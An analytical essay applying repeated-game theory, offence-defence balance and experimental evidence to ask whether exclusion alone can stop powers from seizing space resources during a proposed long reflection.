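# Temptation and Punishment: Can Withheld Cooperation Restrain Powers from Seizing Space Resources?

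## Restraint among powers that cannot conquer one another

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which people, already safe from extinction and comparable catastrophes, would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems, while they worked out what is worth doing. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to spread the idea, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 onwards and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

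Waiting of this kind works only if everyone who could settle space waits. Those able to settle it might eventually include several states, blocs, companies or societies run by AI systems, each able to act on its own in space (a "power"). If one power could defeat all the others, it could order them to wait. If none can, the main penalty left for breaking the agreement is exclusion, in which the other powers stop trading with the violator, stop sharing knowledge with it and end their joint projects. This may not be enough to deter a power from breaking the agreement.

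### What the long reflection asks for

MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected the early statements of the idea. In one interview, MacAskill describes a civilisation that has cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and has far more intelligence and technology than ours. It then spends tens of thousands of years on a single research project, working out what is of value, and does little about moving to the stars. He pictures perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another interview, he suggests a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, also quoted in the collection, gives spreading to the stars as its example of a decision that might deserve such a delay.

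The case for waiting rests on past moral errors. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects that people today hold views their descendants will find just as bad. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if settlers had left a few hundred years ago, they might have carried slavery across the galaxy. It also argues that the wait could be short, because AI systems might soon do more reflecting in a few years than people could do in a thousand.

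Humanity as a whole would lose very little by delaying. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord points out that the share lost each year is small. A single power that delays could lose more, since the stars it leaves alone may go to a rival.

This is why nearly universal restraint is not enough. The air gets cleaner even if only nine countries in ten cut their pollution, but a single power can take the stars that nine others leave alone. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill also worries about the balance of power. A country or company that grabbed unclaimed resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent material one, and could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. A power that waits while another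 seizes resources may therefore lose its standing as well as its share of the stars.

Critics doubt that safety can come first and reflection afterwards. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their objection that getting extinction risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is meant for. This is a serious problem for the two-stage plan but less of one for the narrower agreement discussed here, because powers that have already made some irreversible choices can still agree to leave other star systems alone for a while.

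### One authority or many

The simplest enforcer is a single dominant authority, either a world government or one country that no one else can resist. It could watch every launch site and stop any ship. It might also last. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such an authority could set AI systems to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

But MacAskill thinks careful reflection becomes less likely under a dictator, who need never hear an opposing argument. He also suspects that people who gain that much power would tend to be unusually cruel or narcissistic. In *How to Make the Future Better* he recommends preventing any single country from becoming dominant, because even a democracy could slide into autocracy once its economy and army no longer need human labour.

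A world of several powers avoids that danger but has no one to enforce restraint. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government, not disorder as such. Under anarchy, each power must find it worthwhile to keep waiting, year after year. Treaties enforced by AI systems might restrain the powers without a ruler, but the powers would first have to agree to set them up. Restraint also depends on whether several powers could coexist for that long without one conquering the rest.

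### Defence dominance

The standard treatment of that worry is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage, meaning that protecting and holding territory is easier than attacking and taking it. One measure of this advantage is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend far less than a dollar, even a weak state can hold out against a strong one. Defence dominance is the extreme case, in which holding territory or resources costs far less than taking them by force.

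Geography strongly affects this balance. Oceans and mountain ranges slow an attacker and expose him while he crosses. Jervis remarked that anarchy would be much less of a problem if all states were self-sufficient islands, and star systems look like an extreme case of such islands.

Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the fullest popular account of how war between such islands might go, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The analysis imagines two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, each with the energy of all its stars and nothing useful left to invent. The attacker has three weapons worth considering.

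A giant laser gives no warning, since the first light to arrive is the attack. But the attacker aims with old information. An attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the target has had five million years to move. The beam can still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but it will almost never hit a habitat that changes course at random.

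Projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light can steer, which solves the aiming problem, but they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. At 90% of light speed, the warning could be as long as 250,000 years. Defending also takes fewer resources than attacking, because the defender need not destroy the projectile. A laser can heat its surface and push it to one side, sending it into empty space.

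Invasion fleets do worst, because they have to brake on arrival, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy with all its industry at hand.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of Millidge's analysis, objects that laser beams spread with distance far more than he allowed. The standard formula supports this objection. A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, firing near-infrared light from Andromeda, would light up a patch some 30 million kilometres in radius, far too diffuse for the pinpoint strikes he described. Such strikes would need a mirror around 100 million kilometres wide. (The review's own figure is at least a thousand times larger, which looks like a mistake.) The review also estimates that pushing aside a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is a large amount of energy. Yet accelerating that projectile to 90%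 of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times more, so the defender keeps the advantage. The review similarly finds that Millidge's conclusion probably holds, although several of the steps towards it do not.

All of this concerns galaxies, but powers that break a long reflection would start with nearby stars, where the same arithmetic gives rather different results.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the attacker's information when a beam lands | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Radius of the patch a 1,000 km mirror lights up |
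|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years (nearest stars) | 8 years | about 5 months | about 50 km |
| 50,000 light years (across the galaxy) | 100,000 years | about 5,600 years | about 600,000 km |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | over 250,000 years | about 30 million km |

Between neighbouring stars, the beam stays narrow and the warning time shrinks to months. A small habitat could protect itself by moving. If it changed its speed by ten metres per second, about the pace of a sprinter, it could be some two and a half million kilometres from its expected position eight years later, and the attacker would need billions of shots to cover the area where it might be. Planets cannot avoid an attack this way, and neither can the huge fixed structures that would collect a star's energy most efficiently. A power that wanted to be safe might have to give up those structures, so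 defence requires a greater sacrifice than it first appears.

A moderate advantage for the defence may not be enough, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then sufficient to keep the peace. As the balance shifts toward the offence, their welfare first falls and later recovers, so they do worst when the balance is intermediate. The balance between neighbouring star systems could conceivably fall in that range.

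Another assumption is that the two sides are equal. The unsigned review calls this circular, and the objection is fair, since two equal sides with nothing left to invent are among the most likely to reach a stalemate. The assumption is especially problematic for a long reflection, because a power that seizes resources early may no longer be equal to the others.

It also has little bearing on the next few decades. Wiblin stresses that his conclusion holds for a dispersed, mature civilisation, and that humanity still lives on a single planet with a perfectly predictable orbit. In a November 2026 episode of the podcast carried by Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, the speakers discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space altogether, since SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is in service. One guest, the researcher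 Avi Parrack, expects the country to build that capability but not use it. If the United States did use it, the world would have a single dominant authority and the problem of restraint among equals would not arise.

Defence dominance is therefore a reasonable guess for powers that have spread out and live far apart, but a much less reliable one for rivals that still share a solar system.

### First come, permanently served

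Where defence dominance does hold, it matters greatly who arrives first. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that territory kept changing hands in the past because defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone found a way to overcome them. A civilisation that has already invented everything would make no more such discoveries, so if star systems are still easy to defend at that point, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

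The rule for allocating star systems would then shape what followed. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power at settlement would keep it. An auction would likewise entrench whoever was richest. A more principled procedure could also go wrong if its principle were mistaken. MacAskill allows that owners might later sell or give away some of their systems, but he expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one. This is a strong reason to think before allocating anything, but unfortunately also a strong reason to seize systems before others do.

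Defence dominance protects those who seize territory as well as its rightful owners. Jervis noted that an attacker who can quickly put up good defences may be able to keep what he took in his first advance. His example was the First World War, when the strength of the defence made it very hard for Britain and France to push the German army out of France. A power that seizes an empty star system can set up defences without first winning a battle, leaving the others with the harder task of attacking.

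### The game the powers are in

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model for situations like this one. Here, two powers, A and B, each decide whether to wait or seize. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well each power does by its own standards, and only their order matters for now.

| | B waits | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
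| A seizes | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A does better by seizing (5 instead of 3). If B seizes, A still does better by seizing (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both seize and each ends up with 1, although each would have received 3 if both had waited. Both seizing is an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own plan. It is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

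Jervis used the same model to explain when cooperation becomes more likely. The chances rise when a side gains little by exploiting the other (a smaller 5) or loses little by being exploited (a larger 0). They also rise when mutual cooperation brings large gains, when mutual hostility is harmful, or when each side expects the other to cooperate.

The incentives change in a repeated game, where the players face the same choice each round, see what the others did before, and do not know of any final round. Each can then adopt a plan such as "wait until anyone seizes, then seize in every round after that". Against that plan, A can still get 5 instead of 3 by seizing, but only once. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3.

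Whether the one good round is worth all the poorer ones depends on how much A cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes the year after. Economists often use a discount rate instead, which is the yearly rate at which future payoffs lose weight. A patient power has a δ close to 1 and a discount rate close to zero. Waiting is an equilibrium of the repeated game if δ is high enough that the discounted value of the cooperation A would lose by seizing is at least as large as the one-time gain. Seizing in every round is also an equilibrium, so patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

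MacAskill uses this kind of reasoning in *How to Make the Future Better*. He suggests that many agreements to slow down, including agreements to leave unclaimed space resources alone, could work as repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and his main example is the United States and China. His optimism has some basis, since neither government would want change so fast that it upset the existing order. But the model assumes that each round starts afresh, and a power that seized a star system in one round would still own it in the next.

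The severity of the punishment also matters. Game theorists describe its limit with the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff per round to which others can hold a player that responds as well as it can. Suppose B cares only about hurting A, and A knows this. In the table, B then seizes in every round, A's best response is to seize too, and A gets 1. No threat can keep A below 1 permanently.

Among states that can invade each other, this floor may be very low, because punishment can go as far as occupation or destruction. Defence dominance raises it. When nobody can break through a power's defences, the worst the others can do is stop cooperating with it, and it keeps whatever it can produce for itself and whatever it has just seized. Defence dominance lets several powers wait without fear of conquest, but it also protects any power that decides to seize resources.

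Jervis remarked in passing that if states could no longer use force, they would have fewer inhibitions about using other kinds of pressure, but he thought such pressure was rarely strong enough to threaten a major state's vital interests. He had the states of the 1970s in mind. A power deciding whether to settle the galaxy might depend on its neighbours much more than those states did, or hardly at all. If force is unavailable, can the loss of future cooperation outweigh what a power gains by seizing resources?

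## The condition for keeping a promise: one-time gain against lost future cooperation

Whether a power keeps the agreement depends on the discount factor, δ, and on three payoffs. The cooperative flow, c, is what a power gets each period while everyone keeps the agreement. The punishment flow, p, is what it gets each period while the others punish it for breaking the agreement. The one-time gain, G, is what it gets on top of c in the period when it breaks the agreement by seizing resources. A period is the time the others need to notice a seizure and respond, assumed for now to be a year.

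### Deriving the condition

A power that keeps waiting gets c this year, c next year (worth δc today), c the year after (worth δ²c), and so on, for a total of c × (1 + δ + δ² + …). If S is the sum in brackets, then δS is the same series without the 1 at the start, so δS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − δ). Waiting is therefore worth c/(1 − δ).

A power that seizes gets c + G this year and p in every later year. By the same arithmetic, seizing is worth c + G + δp/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good as seizing if

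c/(1 − δ) ≥ c + G + δp/(1 − δ).

Subtracting c and the punishment term from both sides leaves

**G ≤ δ(c − p)/(1 − δ).**

The left side is the gain from breaking the agreement. The right side is today's value of all the cooperation the power would lose, starting next year.

The condition is simpler with a discount rate, r. Since δ = 1/(1 + r), the fraction δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/r, and the condition becomes G ≤ (c − p)/r. The same formula holds in continuous time, where payoffs arrive as a steady stream instead of once a year. Investors value a bond that pays interest forever in the same way. At a rate of 1%, losing 2 a year forever is equivalent to losing 200 today.

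Solving for δ gives the least patience that will keep a power waiting:

**δ ≥ G/(G + c − p).**

In the wait-or-seize game, c is 3, p is 1 and G is 2, so δ must be at least 0.5. If c is instead 10 and p is 8, punishment reduces a power's payoff by a fifth. If G is 6, δ must then be at least 6/8, or 0.75. If G is 2,000, δ must be at least 2,000/2,002, or about 0.999.

| One-time gain, G (with c = 10, p = 8) | Least δ | Highest yearly discount rate | Time for a future payoff to lose half its weight |
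|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 33% | about 2 years |
| 20 | 0.909 | 10% | about 7 years |
| 200 | 0.990 | 1% | about 70 years |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | about 700 years |

A power with a δ of 0.999 gives a permanent loss ten times as much weight as a power with a δ of 0.99, though the two figures look similar. The last row describes a power that cares half as much about the year 2700 as about the present. Few governments today seem to plan that way, though a future power might.

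The highest tolerable discount rate is (c − p)/G, so halving the penalty, c − p, lowers it as much as doubling the gain, G. The condition also has to hold for each power separately, so nine patient powers with a lot to lose cannot make up for a tenth that is impatient or nearly self-sufficient.

### The folk theorem

As the discount rate r falls towards zero, (c − p)/r grows without limit. A sufficiently patient power can therefore be deterred from a seizure however large G is, provided G is finite and punishment leaves the violator at least slightly worse off. For example, a power with a discount rate of one in a million would give up a one-time gain of 10,000 units to avoid losing 0.01 units a year.

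Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. James Friedman published an important version in 1971, and Fudenberg and Maskin restated and strengthened it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). Friedman started from a one-shot equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the game played once, such as both sides seizing. If every player prefers some other outcome to this equilibrium, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to play the one-shot equilibrium forever after any violation. The threat is credible because no player can do better by deviating while the others carry it out.

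A harsher threat may not be credible. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) explain in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that if punishing a violator also hurts the punishers, they may prefer not to do it when the time comes, which makes the threat empty. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that every player would still want to follow after any history of play, including a violation.

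Fudenberg and Maskin proved that patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. In their proof for two players, after a violation each player holds the other to at most its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to cooperation. If either player departs from the punishment, the punishment restarts.

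With three or more players, the theorem needs another assumption, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. For example, it fails in a game where three players always receive identical payoffs, however patient they are, because nobody can punish one player without hurting the other two equally. Powers with their own territories and economies should meet this assumption easily, since one can do badly while its neighbours prosper. In the proof, players who carry out a punishment also receive a small reward, which real powers might not be able to arrange.

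Sufficiently patient powers can therefore deter each other from breaking ranks during a long reflection if the prize is a one-time gain, even an enormous one. But a seized star system may keep benefiting its owner. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) note in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* that in games where one round changes the next, a violation can bring long-run benefits too, and that folk theorems for such games assume, in effect, that the long-run losses from punishment exceed those benefits.

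### How harsh a penalty can be

Patience works only by magnifying the yearly loss, c − p, so it matters how low the others can push p. The limit is the minmax payoff, m. In any equilibrium, a player knows the others' plans and can choose its best reply to them in every round. By definition, that reply never gives it less than m. Whatever punishment the others devise, then, the violator's average payoff cannot fall below m, and the most they can hope to deter is

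G ≤ δ(c − m)/(1 − δ).

In the wait-or-seize game, the one-shot equilibrium already gives each side its minmax payoff of 1, so no threat can be harsher than Friedman's. This isn't true of a cartel whose members agree to limit output and keep prices high. If the cartel collapses into ordinary competition, each firm usually still makes some profit. The other firms could punish a cheat more severely by flooding the market until nobody made a profit, but they would also hurt themselves.

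The economist Dilip Abreu worked out how severe a credible punishment can be. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), he thought this severity was what mainly determines how much a cartel can achieve. In his two-phase punishment for cartels, every firm suffers one very bad period, and then all of them move to a steady phase that lasts as long as nobody deviates again. The prospect of the steady phase gives the firms a reason to go through with the bad period.

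In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) extended the idea to repeated games in general. He showed that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, the one that gives that player the lowest payoff. An "optimal penal code" lists these equilibria, one per player. If a player breaks the agreement, everyone switches to that player's worst equilibrium, and if the player then resists the punishment, everyone starts it again.

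A power that took one asteroid could face the same punishment as a power that took a hundred star systems. Abreu proved that a simple penal code, in which the punishment depends only on who the violator was, can sustain any path of play that more complicated threats can. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004) found in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that if players move one after another within each round, the punishment sometimes has to depend on what the violator did as well. Powers that respond to each other's launches as they happen may be in a game of this kind.

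A fine shows how the restarting works. If m is 8 and δ is 0.75, permanent punishment is worth 8/(1 − 0.75) = 32 to the power with c = 10. Suppose the others offer to readmit the violator if it pays a fine of 8. If it accepts, it gets 10 − 8 = 2 that year and 10 a year afterwards, which is worth 2 + 0.75 × 40 = 32. If it refuses, it gets 8 that year and faces the same demand the next year, which is worth 8 + 0.75 × 32 = 32. The violator is therefore just willing to pay, and the fine deters a seizure exactly as well as permanent punishment does.

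A fine lets the others get their trading partner back. If the fine were larger, the violator would prefer to stay out. In the year the violator pays, its payoff is well below m, but its average payoff is not, so the floor still holds. Deterring a gain of 2,000 would take a fine of about 2,000, or two hundred years of the power's income, so the power would have to pay over centuries or hand back what it took.

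### Exclusion as the harshest penalty

Defence dominance raises m by ruling out conquest, and two short arguments show exactly how far.

Suppose a power can produce 8 a year without outside help. If all the others exclude it, it gets only 8, so its minmax payoff, m, is at most 8. But the others cannot break through its defences, so it can always produce 8 for itself, and m is at least 8. The minmax payoff therefore equals what the power earns alone, and exclusion is the harshest penalty available.

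This removes most of the benefit of a well-designed penal code. The others can design a shorter punishment, such as the fine, but not a harsher one. Whether the power keeps its promise then depends on how much it gains from cooperation.

| Worst the others can do (with c = 10) | Minmax payoff, m | Highest discount rate at which a gain of 2,000 is deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer the violator and take everything | 0 | 0.5% |
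| Exclude a power that gets half its payoff from cooperation | 5 | 0.25% |
| Exclude a power that gets a fifth of its payoff from cooperation | 8 | 0.1% |
| Exclude a power that gets a hundredth of its payoff from cooperation | 9.9 | 0.005% |

Losing the option of conquest makes deterrence only twice as hard if the powers depend on each other for half of what they have, but a hundred times as hard if they are nearly self-sufficient. If a power gains nothing from the others, c equals m and it cannot be deterred, however patient it is.

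The argument is too favourable to the violator because it leaves out the resources needed for guards and shields, which are required even when defence has the advantage. Rivals who kept a threatening fleet nearby could force a violator to maintain its defences every year, and perhaps to do without large fixed structures around its star. If this took 1 a year from the violator, m would fall from 8 to 7 and the highest tolerable discount rate for a gain of 2,000 would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. That is a real improvement, but the rivals would also have to spend resources on the fleet, and a threat of force goes beyond exclusion.

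### When the temptation changes

So far G has been fixed. In practice it would vary from year to year, and the agreement would have to hold in the years when G was largest.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this problem in cartels. When demand is high, a firm that undercuts its partners can win many more sales than usual. The punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal, so the penalty does not grow as much as the gain. Suppose a firm could gain 10 by cheating in an ordinary year and 30 in a boom, but would lose future profits worth 18 if the cartel broke up. It will cheat in the boom, because 30 is more than 18. To prevent this, the cartel has to lower its agreed price during the boom until cheating brings in no more than 18.

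In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, cartels therefore charge less than they otherwise could when demand is highest. They found this consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices over the business cycle. These cases do not prove the theory, because prices can fall in a boom for other reasons.

For the powers, a boom might be a breakthrough in propulsion that suddenly made it easy to reach a thousand stars. G would jump, while the value of trade and shared knowledge might not change. A long reflection lasting 10,000 years would probably include several such booms. The powers could copy the cartel and ask less of each other at those times, for example by letting everyone settle a few nearby systems. But this would be harder to reverse after the boom than a cartel's price cut, because the powers could not easily empty a star system once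 people lived there.

The temptation also depends on how much an agreement requires. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. The paper argues that states mostly sign shallow treaties. It was a reply to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement does not matter much.

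If two countries each agree to cut their tariffs from 20% to 19%, for example, neither gains much by cheating. If they agree to abolish tariffs, both benefit more from the agreement, but each also gains more by secretly protecting its own industries. Whether a deeper agreement is easier or harder to keep depends on which grows faster, the value of cooperation or the temptation to cheat. If the value rose in proportion to the depth of the agreement and the temptation rose with the square of the depth, doubling the depth would halve the highest discount rate at which the agreement held.

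A promise to leave every other star system alone for thousands of years would be about as deep as an agreement can get, so the good record of existing space law is weak evidence that it would hold. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory on the Moon or any other celestial body. No state has openly done so, but none has yet been in a position to profit much from it.

The powers could begin with a shallow agreement, such as a twenty-year ban on probes to other stars, which might hold even if a permanent ban would not.

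### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have run many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, though nobody can run one on galactic powers. In the usual design, pairs of volunteers play for money through a computer. After each round, the computer continues the game with a fixed probability, so the players never know which round will be the last. That probability serves as δ, because a player collects the next round's payoff only if there is a next round.

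Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Some of the papers tested only games played once, where δ is zero. Dal Bó and Fréchette measured temptation as the gain from cheating divided by the value of cooperation per round, or G/(c − p). The condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium is the same as for the powers.

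Subjects generally learn to respond to the condition. In the first repeated game they play, 51% cooperate in the opening round when cooperation can be an equilibrium and 34% when it can't. By the seventh game, the figures are 49% and 14%. The gap widens almost entirely because cooperation falls when it can't be an equilibrium. In their own earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation lasts as subjects gain experience only if it can be an equilibrium.

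Patience also affects cooperation more as subjects gain experience. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had each subject play a single repeated game against a programmed opponent. Raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette used newer data to estimate cooperation under the same payoffs if subjects played several repeated games. Their estimate rises from 49% to 62% in the first game, a similarly weak effect, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

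Subjects also seem to care whether a game could continue, not just how long it is likely to last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that might always continue with games of the same expected length that had a known last round. People cooperated significantly more in the open-ended games.

The 2011 experiment, which had 266 subjects and six combinations of payoffs and δ, shows the effect of temptation most clearly. The table gives the estimated share of subjects who followed the plan of never cooperating.

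| Temptation, G/(c − p) | Least δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium | Never cooperate when δ = 0.5 | Never cooperate when δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.08 | 49% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 76% | 11% |
| 2.57 | 0.72 | 91% | 66% |

Cooperation decreases with temptation and increases with patience, as the condition implies. But meeting the condition does not ensure cooperation. With a temptation of 2.57 and a δ of 0.75, cooperation is an equilibrium by a small margin, and two thirds of the subjects never cooperated. With a temptation of 0.67 and a δ of 0.5, the margin is wider, but three quarters of subjects still never cooperated.

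One reason is that people do not know what their partner will do. The condition compares cooperating with cheating on someone who is sure to cooperate until cheated. It leaves out what a player loses by cooperating with someone who cheats straight away. Suppose instead that a player thinks there is an even chance that the partner will cooperate until cheated or will never cooperate at all. Then the least δ becomes

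δ ≥ (G + ℓ)/(G + ℓ + c − p),

where ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a cheat, compared with both sides cheating. In the wait-or-seize game, ℓ is 1, and the least δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

This stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better. By the fifteenth game, 63% of subjects cooperated in the opening round if their game passed the test, against 20% if it did not. Two of the pooled treatments had the same δ (0.875) and small temptations (0.33 and 0.5), but differed in the loss from being exploited. About 86% of subjects cooperated when that loss was 0.33 times the value of cooperation, and about a third did when it was 3.5 times.

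That result is worrying for a long reflection. A power that waits while a rival seizes the nearest thousand stars could lose a great deal, so ℓ might be very large. Powers could then fail to cooperate even though each would happily wait if it were sure the others would too.

Other evidence on temptation is more mixed. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. It defined temptation as the share of the cheating payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator, which is 40% in the wait-or-seize game. Risk is the share of the mutual-cheating payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a cheat. Temptation best explained differences in cooperation among games with a fixed number of rounds, and risk among games played once. An earlier version (Mengel, 2015) also found that a longer horizon did more to contain temptation,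 as the theory would suggest.

Later work casts doubt on her result for games played once. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed her 73 one-shot games. When they kept only the 36 that fully met the standard definition of a prisoner's dilemma, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect, though the sample was small. They then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people, varying one feature of the payoffs at a time. Temptation reduced cooperation when each person played eight different games, but not when each person played only one. The most reliable influence was how much better mutual cooperation was than mutual cheating (c − p), so people apparently respond to the value of cooperation even when they won't play together again.

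The experiments involve far smaller temptations than the powers might face. The largest temptation in the pooled data is 2.57 times the value of cooperation per round, and the highest δ is 0.95. A power that stood to gain 2,000 once and lose 2 a year would face a temptation 1,000 times the yearly value of cooperation.

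## What a power would gain by seizing space resources early

The largest gain in the examples so far was 2,000, for a power that normally gets 10 a year. Space has so many more resources than Earth that a real seizure could bring in far more. The temptation depends on what the power would have got by waiting and what it wants the resources for.

### The size of the prize

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimated how much power a civilisation could use at each stage of its expansion into space.

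| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use (2021) | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| All stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion |

The last row is an upper limit, because it includes every galaxy that something travelling at the speed of light could reach. These about 20 billion galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars, which is 100 billion per person if shared equally among ten billion people. The volume within range grows with the cube of the distance, so probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

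A power that controlled the Sun's output would probably have enough energy to go after resources in other star systems and galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagined a swarm of solar collectors built from the planet Mercury, which they thought automated machinery could take apart in 31 years. The swarm would power a launcher that fired probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build whatever else it needs from local rock. If each replicator weighed 30 grams, launching all the probes would take between 24 minutes and six hours of the swarm's output, depending on how fast they flew and how they slowed down on arrival. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill similarly estimates that sending small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every accessible galaxy would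 take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy.

These figures depend strongly on the replicator's weight, and nobody has built one yet. With replicators of 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treated as a cautious upper limit, the same launch would take between 754 and 11,400 years. But a power could start with fewer targets, and by the same figures, sending heavy probes to a single galaxy would take at most about eight minutes of the swarm's output. The difficult step is getting control of the Sun's energy, and a power could do that without leaving the solar system.

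### A temporary lead made permanent

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson explains how the permanent lead that worries MacAskill could come about. If a country far ahead in AI came to produce 90% of the world's output, the others would ordinarily catch up once it eventually ran out of things to invent. But if it claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to its output while it was still ahead, it would hold 90% of them, and keep them even after its rivals had learned everything it knew. Davidson thinks a country that controlled nearly all of the solar system could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

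Davidson is less sure that seizing space resources could enlarge a country's lead. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw that they would be dominated and hurried to claim their own. It could take more if arriving first let it shut the others out, or if it persuaded them to let it go ahead by convincing them that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves this question open. He also sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, and he warns that raw materials might run short before energy does.

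A power may be tempted to seize space resources early even if the first mover wouldn't get nearly everything. The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output. Suppose AI raised this to 60% for a few decades, and it then fell back to 25% before the long reflection ended. If the powers waited until then and divided space according to their economic strength, the United States would get 25%. If it instead seized resources in proportion to its output while it was ahead, it would get 60%. If its lead were going to last, it would get 60% either way and would have little reason to break the agreement to wait. Restraint is therefore hardest for a leader that expects the others to catch up, unless the agreement promises it a larger share than it could later demand.

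### More, sooner, and before anyone else

A power could gain in three ways by seizing resources rather than waiting. It gets the resources sooner. It may get a share f that is larger than the s it would have received in an agreed division. It also insures itself against a rival seizing first.

Suppose s is 25% and f is 60%, and that the powers plan to wait 10,000 years. The power thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will break the agreement in that time and leave the power with only 5%. For now, suppose the power values resources in proportion to their quantity and does not care when it gets them.

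| What seizing provides | Calculation | Gain, in percentage points of all reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier start | 25% × 10,000 / 5 billion | 0.00005 |
| A larger share | 60% − 25% | 35 |
| Insurance | 10% × (25% − 5%) | 2 |

An earlier start is worth little because, by Ord's figures, each year of delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

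In absolute terms, losing one part in five billion means losing about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay forfeits the chance of more than ten trillion human lives in our supercluster of galaxies alone. Yet it concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, because reducing the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

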